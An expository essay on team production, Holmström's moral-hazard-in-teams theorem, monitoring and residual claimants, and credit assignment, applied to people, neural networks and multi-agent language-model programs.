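# Team production, moral hazard in teams and credit assignment among the parts of an agent

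## Teams, hidden effort and agents made of parts

Team production is work in which several contributors make one output that does not break down into a separate output for each of them. The usual example is two people lifting heavy cargo into a truck together. The total weight loaded does not show how much each person lifted. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz built a theory of the firm on this case in 1972. In 1982 Bengt Holmström proved that, when effort is hidden, no rule for sharing all the proceeds among the members will in general get each of them to work as hard as would be best for the group.

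Computer scientists face a related problem, which they call credit assignment. When a machine with many components produces one result, good or bad, whoever trains it has to work out which components to strengthen and which to weaken. Both problems arise in an agent that itself consists of parts, such as a person with conflicting wishes or a program in which several language models work together. Whether the parts can reward each other properly when only their joint result is visible depends largely on how closely they resemble the two lifters.

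### Two lifters and one number

Suppose the day's load earns $120 if both people lift hard, $80 if only one does, and $60 if neither does. Lifting hard is tiring, and each person would want $25 to make up for it.

Economists use "effort" to mean a costly contribution that the contributor chooses and that others cannot see directly. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warned against taking the word literally, since the same model covers a lawyer serving a client or a chief executive serving a board. For the lifters, effort would include taking care not to drop things.

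The marginal product of a contribution is the change in total output that a small change in that contribution causes while everyone else's contribution stays the same. The idea still applies when there are only two levels of effort, although the change is then not small. One person's hard lifting adds $40 if the partner is also lifting hard and $20 if the partner is coasting. This is team production because the amount one person's effort adds depends on what the other does. If the two worked on separate piles of light boxes, each person's work would add the same amount whatever the other did.

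Effort levels are efficient when they maximise total output minus total cost. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Holmström's proof, writes this difference as x(a) − Σ vᵢ(aᵢ), where a is the list of everyone's efforts, x(a) is the output they yield and vᵢ(aᵢ) is the cost to member i of effort aᵢ. For the lifters, the difference is $70 if both lift hard, $55 if only one does and $60 if neither does, so efficiency requires both to lift hard. When effort can vary smoothly, each member's marginal product equals that member's marginal cost of effort at the efficient levels.

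A contract is a rule, agreed in advance, that sets pay based on what the parties can observe, which here is only the day's total. Suppose the lifters agree to split the proceeds equally. If both lift hard, each gets $60, or $35 after subtracting the $25 cost of fatigue. If one coasts while the other works, the proceeds fall to $80 and each gets $40, but the one who coasts has no fatigue to subtract. Coasting reduces the proceeds by $40, but the person who coasts loses only $20 of that and avoids $25 of fatigue. The one still working is left with $15 after fatigue and would do better to coast too, for $30.

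Both lifters coasting is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one can gain by changing only their own choice. It is the only one in this example, and it leaves each lifter $5 worse off than if both had worked. The cause is what economists call moral hazard, the temptation to give too little effort when effort is hidden and others bear part of the loss. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from adverse selection, in which the hidden thing is a fact about the person that predates the work. For example, a lifter might conceal a bad back when the foreman hires him.

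Chance plays no part in this example. Holmström shows that if one person loaded the truck under the same conditions, the employer could easily get efficient effort by paying a fixed wage when output reaches the efficient level and nothing when it falls short. This works because a shortfall would prove that the worker slacked. With two lifters, the employer can tell from a load worth $80 that someone slacked, but not who.

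### Credit assignment

A win at chess is also a single number that results from many contributions. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky asked, "How can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" He thought that sharing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions receives a millionth of it, worked only for machines whose components were nearly independent, and that such machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems. Equal shares work badly for the lifters too, but for a different reason. Minsky's concern was that an equal share gives a component no information about what it did.

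Minsky's cautionary example was a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated a random program of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer, ran it, and checked whether it performed a small task such as computing the logical AND of two bits. After each success, it reinforced every instruction in the program at its particular location. The machine learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Part of the trouble, Minsky wrote, was that changing one instruction at a time made the steps too small. The more basic problem was credit assignment. Whether an instruction is good or bad depends on the others it works with, so credit belongs to working groups of instructions, such as subroutines. He favoured breaking a task into subgoals and rewarding success at each one, which gives the learner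 far more information than a single reward for the whole task.

Researchers came to distinguish temporal credit assignment, where the candidates for credit are actions at different times, from structural credit assignment, where they are different parts of a system. Working out which move decided a chess game is a temporal problem, and working out which of the 64 instructions in Friedberg's program deserve credit is a structural one. Sutton's 1984 dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the temporal problem, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment* (2023) traces to Minsky's paper. Dividing credit among the lifters is a structural problem, as is dividing it among the parts of an agent.

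The line between temporal and structural credit assignment is less firm than the names suggest. Agogino and Tumer's *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* turns a temporal problem into a structural one. For example, a learner walking across a grid towards a goal can be recast as a team by putting a separate decision-maker on each square, which chooses once in which direction the walker leaves that square. The walker then only follows instructions, and the total reward along its path is the team's joint output. Results about team members may therefore also apply to an agent's successive decisions, though the incentive side of the theory needs more than this, since the decision-makers on the squares have no costs of their own.

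Work on language models has made the terminology a little less consistent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls the question of which agent deserves credit "spatial" and reserves "structural" for how credit passes through roles, messages, tool calls and the decision to create an agent. Here "structural" has its older, wider meaning, which covers the question of which part deserves credit.

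### Three kinds of composite agent

Here, a part is any component of a larger agent, and a subagent is a part with preferences of its own. The economic theory is about members who have preferences, so it applies directly only to subagents. It is far from obvious which real parts are subagents.

A person with competing drives is the most familiar candidate. Someone wants to finish a book, and also wants to sleep and see friends. If each wish is a member of the team, the joint output is something like how the year goes. Effort is harder to identify, because a wish does no physical work. The nearest equivalent is perhaps what a wish gives up for a common plan. The wish for sleep, for example, loses an hour every morning and gets little out of the book, and that loss does look like a private cost. Pay is harder still, because a wish can't receive money. Its reward would have to be satisfaction,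 or more say over what the person does next. Reasonable people disagree about whether wishes are steady enough to have preferences over such things and to keep a bargain, and no monitor has records that could settle the question.

In an artificial neural network, the members would be the units, simple elements that each compute a number from their inputs. The connections between them have adjustable strengths, called parameters or weights. A training procedure scores the network's output by its error. As Ananthaswamy explains in *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?*, the procedure has to apportion blame for the error to every parameter, and then it shifts each one slightly to reduce the error. The usual method, backpropagation, calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter. This is in effect the parameter's marginal product, a quantity that the foreman cannot obtain but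 that backpropagation calculates routinely.

The network seems to lack everything else in the lifters' story. A unit's nearest thing to pay is the correction to its weights, which it does not consume or enjoy. Its nearest thing to effort is the number it computes, and computing a large number does not tire it. Two of the four roles therefore have at best a stand-in, and the burden that defines effort is missing. Each part's contribution may be harder to measure in brains, since neuroscientists are unsure whether brains use anything like backpropagation. *Learning to Solve the Credit Assignment Problem* considers one alternative, in which neurons make small random changes and an unspecific signal that reaches all of them indicates whether things improved. This kind of learning gets slow as the number of neurons grows.

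A program assembled from several language models looks more like a firm. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes one for data analysis, in which a planner proposes the steps, a database agent writes the queries, and an analyst interprets the results. Each adds messages to a common history, and the whole system receives one final score between 0 and 1. Something like shirking also appears, since a run can succeed even if some of its messages were redundant. A scheme that marks every step of a successful run as correct rewards those messages too.

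Even so, the terms of the team model fit these agents unevenly. It is not clear whether the team member is the model, the role or the single message, and the same model may well play all three roles. Effort could be the computation an agent spends on checking its work, but whoever runs the program pays for that computation. Pay exists during training, when the score changes the models' weights. Once a developer has frozen the weights and put the program to use, a good score may change nothing in any of the three agents. A private cost appears if someone builds one in, by telling each agent that a careful answer loses it points or by subtracting the cost from its reward. The lifters' problem can then arise in earnest, although a designer has supplied the preferences.

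### Wanting to contribute and knowing who contributed

Team production raises an incentive question, whether a part has reason to contribute, and an inference question, whether anyone can tell what it contributed. They are easy to confuse in the cargo example because it raises both at once.

*The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, counts voting on a politician's record as a form of credit assignment, because voters use past performance to infer who is good. Whether the politician works harder because of the coming vote is a separate matter of incentives. Voters could judge character very well and still have no such effect on a politician who is about to retire.

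Economists have studied the inference problem in teams without the incentive problem. In the theory of teams that Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed, the members of an organisation know different things but share one goal. Groves (1973) points out in *Incentives in Teams* that no incentive problem arises in this case because the members' interests don't conflict. Agogino and Tumer note that if every member of a learning system receives the system's total reward, the members' interests align, but each has trouble distinguishing the effects of its own actions from the effects of everyone else's. This gets harder as the system grows. A neural network would also have the inference problem without the incentive problem if its units have no preferences.

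Groves also considered managers who care only about their pay. He found that a fixed salary plus any positive share of the organisation's payoff, however small, leads them to the best decisions. The head of the organisation needs to know only the total, not who decided badly. The lifters differ from these managers because lifting hard tires them. Without that private cost, the incentive problem would disappear, whether or not the inference problem was solved. A lifter whose partner is working hard needs at least 62.5 per cent of the $40 that lifting hard adds to make it worthwhile, and two people cannot both receive that share of a single total. In his model, Groves did not require the payments to add up to what the organisation earned.

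A contract can depend on evidence about a worker's effort even when the employer has nothing to learn from it. In the model of one employer and one worker, Holmström finds that the best contract pays a bonus when the output is more likely to have come from high effort than from low effort, and docks pay when it is less likely. The employer sets pay as if she were a statistician weighing evidence about what the worker did. But she already knows what he did, because she wrote the contract to make high effort worth his while and in the model he responds as she foresaw. The evidence matters because the worker, when choosing his effort, can foresee that slacking would make lower pay more likely. Holmström shows that an additional signal improves the contract if and only if it carries information about the worker's action beyond what the output already gives.

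Researchers studying teams of language models can take up either question on its own. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deals only with inference. If a written record contains everything a later agent reads, researchers can go back to one message, replace it, and run the program to its end to see how the score changes. On a chain of two agents, ranking the alternative messages with four such reruns gave a correlation of 0.69 with a reference built from sixteen. Two references of that size correlate with each other at only 0.73, so there was little room for improvement. A model trained on the same runs to predict a message's value reached 0.29. A developer can use the method to find out what a message was worth, whether or not any agent had a reason to hold back. However, the method depends on the complete record, and a two-agent chain is about the easiest case.

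*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* instead starts with the agent's reasons for acting. One set of experiments varies the private share an agent would receive, while holding fixed what it can find out by asking, to test whether its willingness to act changes where the theory predicts. In another set, an agent is left to notice, in text it can observe, a signal that helps it predict whether acting will be worthwhile. This information changes what the agent expects to gain from effort, without anyone having to tell it outright what the others are doing.

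## Why joint output is costly to divide, and what a monitor does

A lumber mill can employ a cabinetmaker, or a cabinetmaker can buy wood from a lumberman and work for himself. Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, asked why people sometimes cooperate inside a firm and sometimes across a market. Their example of two men lifting cargo together is part of the answer.

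Alchian and Demsetz argued that an employer has no more power to give orders than a customer has, and they called the contrary belief a delusion. An employer who asks someone to type a letter instead of filing a document is, they said, in the same position as a shopper who asks a grocer for one brand of tuna instead of another. Each can only stop dealing with the other party or sue. On their account, a firm differs from a market because several people's inputs go into one joint process and one party is common to all their contracts.

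### The definition of team production

Write Z for the output and Xᵢ and Xⱼ for the amounts of two inputs. Production is team production when

∂²Z/∂Xᵢ∂Xⱼ ≠ 0.

This quantity, the cross partial derivative, is the rate at which the marginal product of one input changes as the amount of the other increases. Alchian and Demsetz's example of production that fails the test is Z = aX² + bY². The marginal product of X is 2aX, which does not depend on Y, so the cross partial derivative is zero and the output divides into aX² from one input and bY² from the other. With Z = XY, the marginal product of X is Y, so the cross partial derivative is 1 and the output cannot be divided this way. The lifters have only two levels of effort, so their equivalent of the cross partial derivative is the $20 difference between what one person's hard lifting adds beside a hard worker and what it adds beside a coaster.

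The formula describes how inputs combine to produce output, not what an observer can see. If two people throw boxes onto one unmarked pile, the output is separable, but nobody can tell from the pile who brought what. An observer who knew the production function and could watch every input, on the other hand, could calculate the marginal products in a team. Alchian and Demsetz link the two by claiming that measuring marginal products, and paying people accordingly, is far more expensive in team production than in separable production. This is plausible for lifting, though they support it with examples rather than measurements. People will accept the expense only if the team produces enough more than its members would separately.

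They list two conditions for team production: "several types of resources are used" and "the product is not a sum of separable outputs of each cooperating resource". These conditions concern technology, and a third creates a problem of organisation: "not all resources used in team production belong to one person".

A man lifting a box alone uses two arms, whose efforts combine much as the lifters' do. He has no reason to spare one arm at the other's expense, since he feels all the strain and keeps all the pay. Alchian and Demsetz discussed only briefly why inputs usually have several owners, noting that the law forbids slavery, that a person who dislikes risk may not want to borrow enough to buy every asset, and that buying and reselling an asset can cost more than renting it.

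Shirking can be a problem among the parts of an agent even if a single company owns every language model in it, because the problem depends on who benefits from the shirking and who bears the loss, not on legal ownership. It would arise if a part gained something by holding back effort and bore only a fraction of the resulting loss.

### Metering, and the price of a rest

Alchian and Demsetz use "meter" to mean both measuring what each input produces and apportioning the rewards, and an organisation has to do both. Sometimes a market does this on its own. A farmer who grows 10 per cent more wheat at the going price receives 10 per cent more money, so the reward goes to the person responsible for the increase. But when two people load a truck together, no market sets a price for each one's contribution.

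A watcher can pick up clues such as how quickly a man moves on to the next box, how many cigarette breaks he takes, and whether the load tilts towards his side. If collecting these clues took no time or effort, neither lifter would gain by slacking, because the other could make him bear the loss. Because it does, part of the loss falls on his partner. Under an equal split, each lifter keeps only half of what his hard work adds.

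Alchian and Demsetz compare the cost of detection to a tax on work. Resting costs a worker less than it costs the team, so he rests more than he would if he bore the full cost. Others will pay to catch him only up to the point where another dollar of watching saves a dollar of output, so some shirking remains. For the lifters that point comes early. After subtracting the cost of fatigue, two hard workers create only $10 a day more than two who shirk, so a foreman who ended all the shirking would be worth at most $10 a day.

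Alchian and Demsetz give the example of professors making private calls on university telephones. Administrators could stop this by tracing each call, but tracing would cost more than the calls themselves. The calls therefore become a perk, and professors' salaries are lower than they would otherwise be. If perfect detection were free, everyone on the staff would prefer it, with fewer private calls and higher pay. Shirking also lowers the marginal product of the other team members when the cross partial derivatives of the production function are positive.

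### Why competition does not cure shirking

Even in a team with no boss, members face competition from outsiders, who can watch the team's output, suspect that someone is overpaid for what he does, and offer to take his place for a smaller share. This threat might deter members from shirking.

Alchian and Demsetz give two reasons why competition from outsiders can't completely prevent shirking. First, an outsider would have to know where the shirking is, and if he could tell, the existing members probably could too. By hypothesis, detecting it from the output alone is costly. Second, once he joins the team, he has at least as much reason to shirk as the person he replaced. Suppose an outsider replaces one of the lifters by accepting five-twelfths of the proceeds instead of half. If both lifters work, he gets $50, or $25 after subtracting the cost of his fatigue. If he coasts, the truck earns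 $80 and he gets about $33. Because his share is smaller, coasting gains him about $8, whereas it gained his predecessor only $5.

### The monitor and the residual

A person who specialises in watching can reduce shirking more efficiently than workers who have to stop lifting to look. In Alchian and Demsetz's account, the monitor also measures output, divides up the rewards, estimates marginal products from the way people work, and tells them what to do and how. They compare the monitor to a football coach, who chooses the tactics, rather than to the team captain, who mostly observes.

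The monitor's own effort is hidden too, so Alchian and Demsetz ask, "But who will monitor the monitor?" Competition for the post puts some pressure on the monitor, but it has the weaknesses already described. Their main answer is to pay the other members agreed amounts and let the monitor keep whatever remains, which makes the monitor the residual claimant.

Suppose a foreman pays each lifter $56 for a day of hard work. Each lifter is left with $31 after fatigue, a dollar more than when both coasted, and the foreman keeps $8 of the $120. If he stops watching and both coast, the truck earns $60. He has no evidence against either lifter, so he still owes $112 and loses $52. His income falls by $60, the full drop in output. A foreman on a flat salary of $8 would lose nothing by not watching. Holmström later found that an outsider can be useful even without monitoring, as a budget breaker who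 keeps or supplies the difference when the members' pay does not add up to the output.

Besides being the residual claimant, the monitor needs to observe how the inputs behave and to be the one party common to all the contracts, so that he can change one person's terms without renegotiating with everyone. He also needs the right to alter the team's membership. Any member can quit, but only the monitor can remove somebody else and keep the team going. He can also sell his whole position. Alchian and Demsetz define the owner of the classical firm by these five rights together. The right to sell presumably strengthens the others, since a monitor who improves the team can collect the value of the improvement even if he leaves before it pays off.

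They did not think the arrangement suited every kind of work. Sharing the residual among all the members would strengthen the workers' incentives but weaken the monitor's, and in a large team they expected the loss from the monitor's extra shirking to exceed the gain from the workers' extra effort. An equal partner bears half of the loss from their own slacking in a team of two, but only a tenth in a team of ten. So they predicted that profit-sharing would mostly appear in small teams.

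They similarly predicted that professional work that is hard to supervise, such as a lawyer's, would be supervised more loosely and done by partners who share the profits and so have some reason to monitor themselves. A foreman can direct dock workers in detail without loading the truck himself, but to direct a lawyer's preparation of a case in the same detail, a supervisor would nearly have to prepare the case, and watching the lawyer at his desk reveals little about what he is thinking.

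### Whether the monitor must be the boss

The metering problem does not obviously require the monitor to employ the workers. In a story the economist John McManus printed in 1975, teams of men hauled boats up a fast stretch of the Yangtze while an overseer drove them on with a whip. An American passenger demanded that somebody stop him. The captain told her that the men owned the right to draw boats there and had hired the overseer themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Alchian and Demsetz (1972), Dallas Cowboys Edition* uses a shorter version of the story to illustrate that workers can hire a boss as readily as a boss can hire workers.

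The story that Chinese boatmen hired a man to whip them is a weak anecdote. McManus heard it from the economist Steven Cheung, who heard it from his mother. Gelman (2022) quotes Cheung's 2018 account in *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them?* As a child refugee in wartime Guangxi, Cheung travelled by river from Liuzhou to Guiping, a route that doesn't seem to go near the Yangtze. Men on the banks dragged the boat with ropes under an overseer with a whip, and his mother told him that the men had hired the overseer. Cheung added that she might have made this up to entertain a seven-year-old, and that he had tried to talk McManus out of publishing it.

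The American passenger does not appear in Cheung's account. By 2015 she was being described as a titled English woman, in a passage that three economists published in a leading journal as a quotation from Cheung. Gelman checked the page they cited and did not find the passage. He distinguishes documented stories, which can refute a theory, from parables, which can only illustrate one, and the story of the boat pullers is a parable.

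The parable still raises the question of whether the foreman needs to own the business. Suppose the lifters hire him at a flat $8, let him dock the pay of anyone he sees slacking, and split the other $112. If he does his work, everyone ends the day exactly as they would if he owned the business. If he dozes, he still gets his $8 and the lifters bear the loss, so they have to watch him. Watching one foreman may well be easier than watching thirty pullers, which is perhaps why the arrangement does not sound absurd. But in a gang of thirty, each puller would get only a thirtieth of the benefit from checking on the foreman.

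Cheung used the pullers to make a different point, that even if all of them were perfectly honest, it would still cost too much to measure each one's effort. The passage is from his 1983 article and is reproduced in a blog post, *Incentives matter* (2008). Honest pullers would move the boat just as fast without this measurement, but there would be no basis for paying each according to his contribution. The problem of inferring contributions would therefore remain even without the problem of incentives.

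A contract can also discipline a monitor without giving him the residual. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed one that works even when the monitor's observations are private and take effort to make. With the lifters, whoever runs the business would secretly ask one of them to coast on a few randomly chosen days and would pay the foreman for reporting those days correctly. A foreman who never looked could not tell those days from the others. Because the lifters sometimes coast, the scheme only comes close to efficient effort, a result economists call virtual enforcement. It also needs someone who can give instructions and keep them secret, which the boat pullers did not have.

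### A vote on who should monitor

In *Monitoring in Teams*, Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach (2011) tested in the laboratory whether workers would choose a monitor who takes a large stake in the output. The details here come from their 2008 draft.

In the experiment, students played in anonymous groups of six, each with five team members and one observer. In each of 30 rounds, every team member received 10 tokens and could keep them or put some into a joint project that tripled their value. Without monitoring, the team split the proceeds equally. Each token put in then returned only 0.6 tokens to its contributor, so a member who cared only about money would contribute nothing.

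Monitoring changed the way the team split the proceeds. Under peer monitoring, each member decided before contributing whether to pay one token for a unit of monitoring. If the group bought enough units (two in some sessions, four in others), half of the proceeds went to members in proportion to what each had put in. If all five members paid, the whole of the proceeds did. Under observer monitoring, the observer alone decided how many units to buy and took a quarter of the proceeds. The return to a member from contributing one token depended on both choices:

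| How the team splits the proceeds | Peers monitor | Observer monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Half equally, half by contribution | 1.80 | 1.35 |
| Entirely by contribution | 3.00 | 2.25 |

A member gains by contributing whenever the figure is above 1. A team that monitored itself could earn each member 29 or 30 tokens a round, compared with 22.5 with an observer and about 10 if monitoring failed and nobody contributed. Self-monitoring was difficult because nobody gains by paying for a unit that isn't needed, and the members could not discuss whose turn it was to pay.

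Each group first played without monitoring, then tried monitoring by peers and by an observer, and then voted three times on which to use. In the 24 groups where both kinds cost the same, the observer won one of the 72 votes. During the trial rounds, peers had reached a split that rewarded contributions in 95 per cent of cases, and observers in 82.5 per cent. After the votes began, peer monitoring made contributing worthwhile in 93 per cent of cases. Members solved the problem of coordinating their monitoring by buying more than they needed as a precaution, which cost little at one token each.

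The result changed when Grosse and colleagues made self-monitoring harder. When they tripled the price of monitoring for peers only, the observer won 11 of the 18 votes, although the groups that kept monitoring themselves mostly succeeded and earned more than those that hired the observer. In another set of eight groups, they made each token contributed cost more than the last, and chose the numbers so that no purely self-interested member would pay for monitoring. Peer monitoring still worked for a while, then declined. One of the eight groups chose the observer at the first vote, four at the second and five at the third.

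That last sequence is the closest the experiment came to the 1972 story, in which a firm emerges because a team fails to monitor itself. Grosse and colleagues found it hard to produce. Small changes to the numbers made the effect disappear, and they concluded that the conditions under which mutual monitoring fails "may be somewhat special".

This counts against Alchian and Demsetz only to the extent that the experiment matches their theory, and in some respects the match is loose. Output was three times the sum of the contributions, so its cross partial derivative was zero and it was not team production by their 1972 definition. Once a group had paid for enough monitoring, the computer could identify each member's exact contribution, whereas a real foreman has to guess from clues such as cigarette breaks and tilting boxes.

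The observer also took a fixed quarter of the output rather than everything above agreed wages. Grosse and colleagues explain that a true residual claimant would have received nothing in their set-up, because paying each member the value of his marginal product would have used up the output. They add that Alchian and Demsetz never spelled out where the monitor's residual comes from. The experiment does test whether people will pay to be measured when the measuring works, and whether they will give up a quarter of the output to have someone else arrange it. Most of the time they paid to be measured, and they avoided the observer for as long as they could manage alone.

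Evidence from workplaces points the same way. Grosse and colleagues cite studies finding that worker-owned and profit-sharing firms tend to have above-average effort and fewer supervisors than average. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti (2015) report that the evidence for free riding in teams has been limited, and that team incentives have often worked well. Some of this may be selection, since firms are more likely to adopt profit-sharing if they expect it to go well. Even so, if shirking made a central owner nearly unavoidable, the evidence of shirking should be clearer.

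### Firms that do not need a team

The comparison between an employer and a shopper leaves out property. An employer who dismisses a secretary keeps the desk, the files and the typewriter, whereas a shopper who stops buying from a grocer has no claim on the shop. Where a job depends heavily on particular equipment, who owns that equipment could decide who works for whom, even if everyone's effort were visible.

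Alchian and Demsetz questioned whether team production is the only source of firms. They imagined a farmer whose wheat is easy to weigh but varies subtly in quality depending on how he grew it. A buyer might want to take over the farm to supervise the growing, even though one farmer, not a team, produces the wheat. Or the buyer might pay for an on-site inspector without forming a firm, much as people having a house built hire an architect to oversee the builders.

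Either firms are a remedy specific to team production, and other kinds of costly measurement call for other contracts, or firms can arise wherever checking on people across a market is expensive. They had not studied the other cases closely. They leaned towards the first view, which they called a conjecture they would readily revise.

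## Holmström's theorem on sharing the whole output

A monitor helps a team by finding out who is slacking. The first theorem in Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) is about a team in which nobody can tell who is slacking and the members have only a rule for dividing their output.

### The statement and its assumptions

A team has n ≥ 2 members. Member i can choose any effort aᵢ ≥ 0, which costs him vᵢ(aᵢ), and the efforts alone determine the output x(a). Each member wants to maximize his pay minus his cost.

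A sharing rule gives member i the pay sᵢ(x) when total output is x. Budget balance requires

s₁(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x

for every x, including outputs that the team never expects to see. Pay can be negative, so a rule may fine one member and give the money to the others.

Border sets out the remaining assumptions. Output and costs rise with effort, and extra effort never adds more to output or costs less than earlier effort did. The output and cost functions are differentiable, meaning they have a definite slope everywhere. At the efficient effort levels, written a*, every member does some work and the output is worth more than the total cost. Under these assumptions, no budget-balanced sharing rule makes a* a Nash equilibrium.

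The theorem depends on everyone working at a*. If efficiency required only one person's effort, the team could give the whole output to that person, who would then bear the whole loss from slacking.

The theorem applies to equal and unequal splits, sliding scales, bonuses for reaching a target and fines that some members pay to others. It does not by itself determine how much the team loses, which depends on the case.

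### A team of n members

Suppose that each unit of effort adds one unit to output, so that x = a₁ + … + aₙ, and that effort a costs a²/2. The marginal product of effort is then 1 and its marginal cost is a, so efficiency requires effort 1 from everyone. This yields an output of n at a total cost of n/2, leaving a surplus of n/2.

If the members share output equally, someone who adds a unit receives only 1/n of it, so he stops when his marginal cost reaches 1/n.

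| Members | Efficient effort | Efficient surplus | Effort under equal sharing | Output under equal sharing | Surplus under equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 |

A team of two loses a quarter of the possible surplus, and a team of ten loses 81 per cent. Total output is 1 whatever the size of the team, so adding members only spreads the same work over more people, which makes it less tiring.

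### The proof for smooth sharing rules

The short version of the proof applies to sharing rules that are themselves differentiable. Write sᵢ′(x) for member i's marginal share, the part of one more unit of output that goes to him. At the efficient levels, each member's marginal product equals his marginal cost:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ*).

A member choosing for himself counts only his own share of what he adds. If a* is an equilibrium, then

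sᵢ′(x*) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ*),

where x* is the output at a*. Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x*) = 1. This applies to every member, so the marginal shares must add up to n. But budget balance means that the members' pay together rises by exactly one unit when output does, so the marginal shares must add up to 1. With two or more members this is a contradiction.

For both members of the two-member team to choose the efficient effort, each would have to keep the whole of every extra unit, so the team would have to pay out two units for each extra one it made. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, calls a member with a marginal share of 1 a residual claimant. A team that pays out exactly what it makes can have only one residual claimant at a time.

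### Why that proof is not enough

Border labels this argument a "Fake Proof". It covers only rules with a definite slope at the efficient output, and many ordinary contracts have no such slope. A bonus for reaching a target, for example, makes pay jump at the target. Such a jump can also induce efficient effort, as in the contract that pays one person loading a truck alone a fixed wage at the efficient output and nothing below it.

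The two-member team could try a sharing rule with a jump. If output reaches 2, each member gets 1. If it falls short, the first member gets nothing and the second takes everything. The first member then has a strong reason to work, but the second can work slightly less, lower output to 1.9, and collect all of it. Any money the rule takes from one member has to go to the other, who then gains from a shortfall.

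The general proof shows that every such attempt fails. Choose a small amount ε. For each member j there is some lower effort, aⱼ(ε), which would reduce output by exactly ε if everyone else stayed at a*. The total is then x* − ε whoever eased off, so each member's pay must be the same in all n cases. To keep member j from easing off, the rule has to cost him at least as much pay as he would save in effort:

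sⱼ(x*) − sⱼ(x* − ε) ≥ vⱼ(aⱼ*) − vⱼ(aⱼ(ε)).

There is one such inequality for each of the n members. The left sides, which are the losses of pay, add up to ε because budget balance makes total pay fall by exactly as much as output. The right sides are the costs that each member would save by easing off alone. Marginal cost equals marginal product at a*, so each saving is close to ε and the n savings add up to about nε. The inequalities therefore require ε to be at least about nε, which is impossible for small ε when n is 2 or more.

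In the example, a member who cuts his effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095, close to the approximate saving of 0.1. Deterring both members of a two-person team takes combined losses of at least 0.19, but output falls by only 0.1. With ten members, the losses must total at least 0.95, while output still falls by only 0.1. In general, the error in treating each saving as ε shrinks faster than ε does, so a small enough ε always produces the contradiction.

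Only one person would be shirking in each case, but the rule has to threaten everyone because total output does not show who it is. The argument compares pay at only two output levels, so it holds even if pay jumps or kinks between them.

### Fixed shares do as well as any other rule

Iwata, in *Team production and constant share*, gets a stronger result by also considering members who work slightly more than their equilibrium effort. In any equilibrium of a budget-balanced rule where every member does some work, the ratios of each member's marginal cost to his marginal product add up to exactly 1. If they added up to more, some member would gain by working slightly less, and if they added up to less, some member would gain by working slightly more. At the efficient effort levels every ratio is 1, so the ratios would add up to n, the number of members.

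Paying each member his ratio as a fixed percentage of the output supports the same efforts as the original rule. A team that wants everyone to work therefore gains nothing from sliding scales or targets, provided that it pays out exactly what it makes and each member settles on a definite level of effort.

In the example, a member with a fixed share of the output gives effort equal to that share. Two members with shares of 90 and 10 per cent produce an output of 1, as equal partners do, but the total cost of effort is higher because one member does nearly all the work, and the surplus is 0.59. Equal shares give the highest surplus, so 0.75 and 0.95 are upper limits for any rule with fixed shares.

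### Separable output makes no difference

Output in the example is the sum of the efforts, so its cross partial derivative is zero and, by Alchian and Demsetz's definition, this is not team production. The members still cannot reach the efficient outcome, because the contract can depend only on the sum.

The proof does not use cross partial derivatives. Holmström defines a team loosely, as "a group of individuals who are organized so that their productive inputs are related", a definition that *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) quotes. Two people who throw boxes onto one unmarked pile are a team in this sense if their pay depends on the pile. Painting each person's boxes a different colour would solve their problem completely. Paint would not help the two lifters, because their work can't be separated in this way, but a foreman might help them.

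The theorem can apply to an agent made of parts in two different situations. The parts' contributions may interact so closely that nobody can separate them, or they may be separate but unrecorded. Better records may help in the first situation, but they solve the problem only in the second.

### The premises, one at a time

The proof assumes that effort is hidden, that the agents are self-interested and choose their effort simultaneously in a single period, that their pay depends only on total output and adds up to it, and that output responds smoothly to effort. Dropping any one of these assumptions can change the result.

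Because effort is hidden, the sharing rule must respond the same way whichever of the n members caused a shortfall in output. If a contract could base pay on each member's effort, it would pay each member for giving effort 1 and dock only the one who fell short. The proof requires only that pay cannot depend on effort. Members may see one another's effort, but if they cannot prove it to whoever pays them, the sharing rule still depends only on output x.

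The theorem assumes that each member cares only about his own pay minus his own cost. If each of the two equal partners also cared about the other's payoff, at half the weight he gives to his own, he would value the half-unit that each extra unit of effort earns his partner at a quarter, and his effort would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If he cared equally about both payoffs, his effort would be 1. The proof also relies on members valuing every dollar equally, because it adds up their losses of pay and compares the sum with the fall in output. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the theorem can fail when members dislike risk, because a team can then punish at random without giving up any output.

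The theorem assumes that pay depends only on total output, which does not follow from effort being hidden, because a contract can sometimes use other evidence of effort. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a team can divide its whole output and still get efficient effort if pay can depend on a ranking of the members' efforts, even an imprecise one. In the two-member team, suppose a referee names the harder worker and is right only 55 per cent of the time when efforts differ by 0.1. Each member gets half the output, and the one named also receives 0.5 from the other. A member who works 0.1 harder than his partner gains 0.05 from the larger output and, on average, another 0.05 from a better chance of being named. He gains the full 0.1 he added to output, so effort 1 is an equilibrium.

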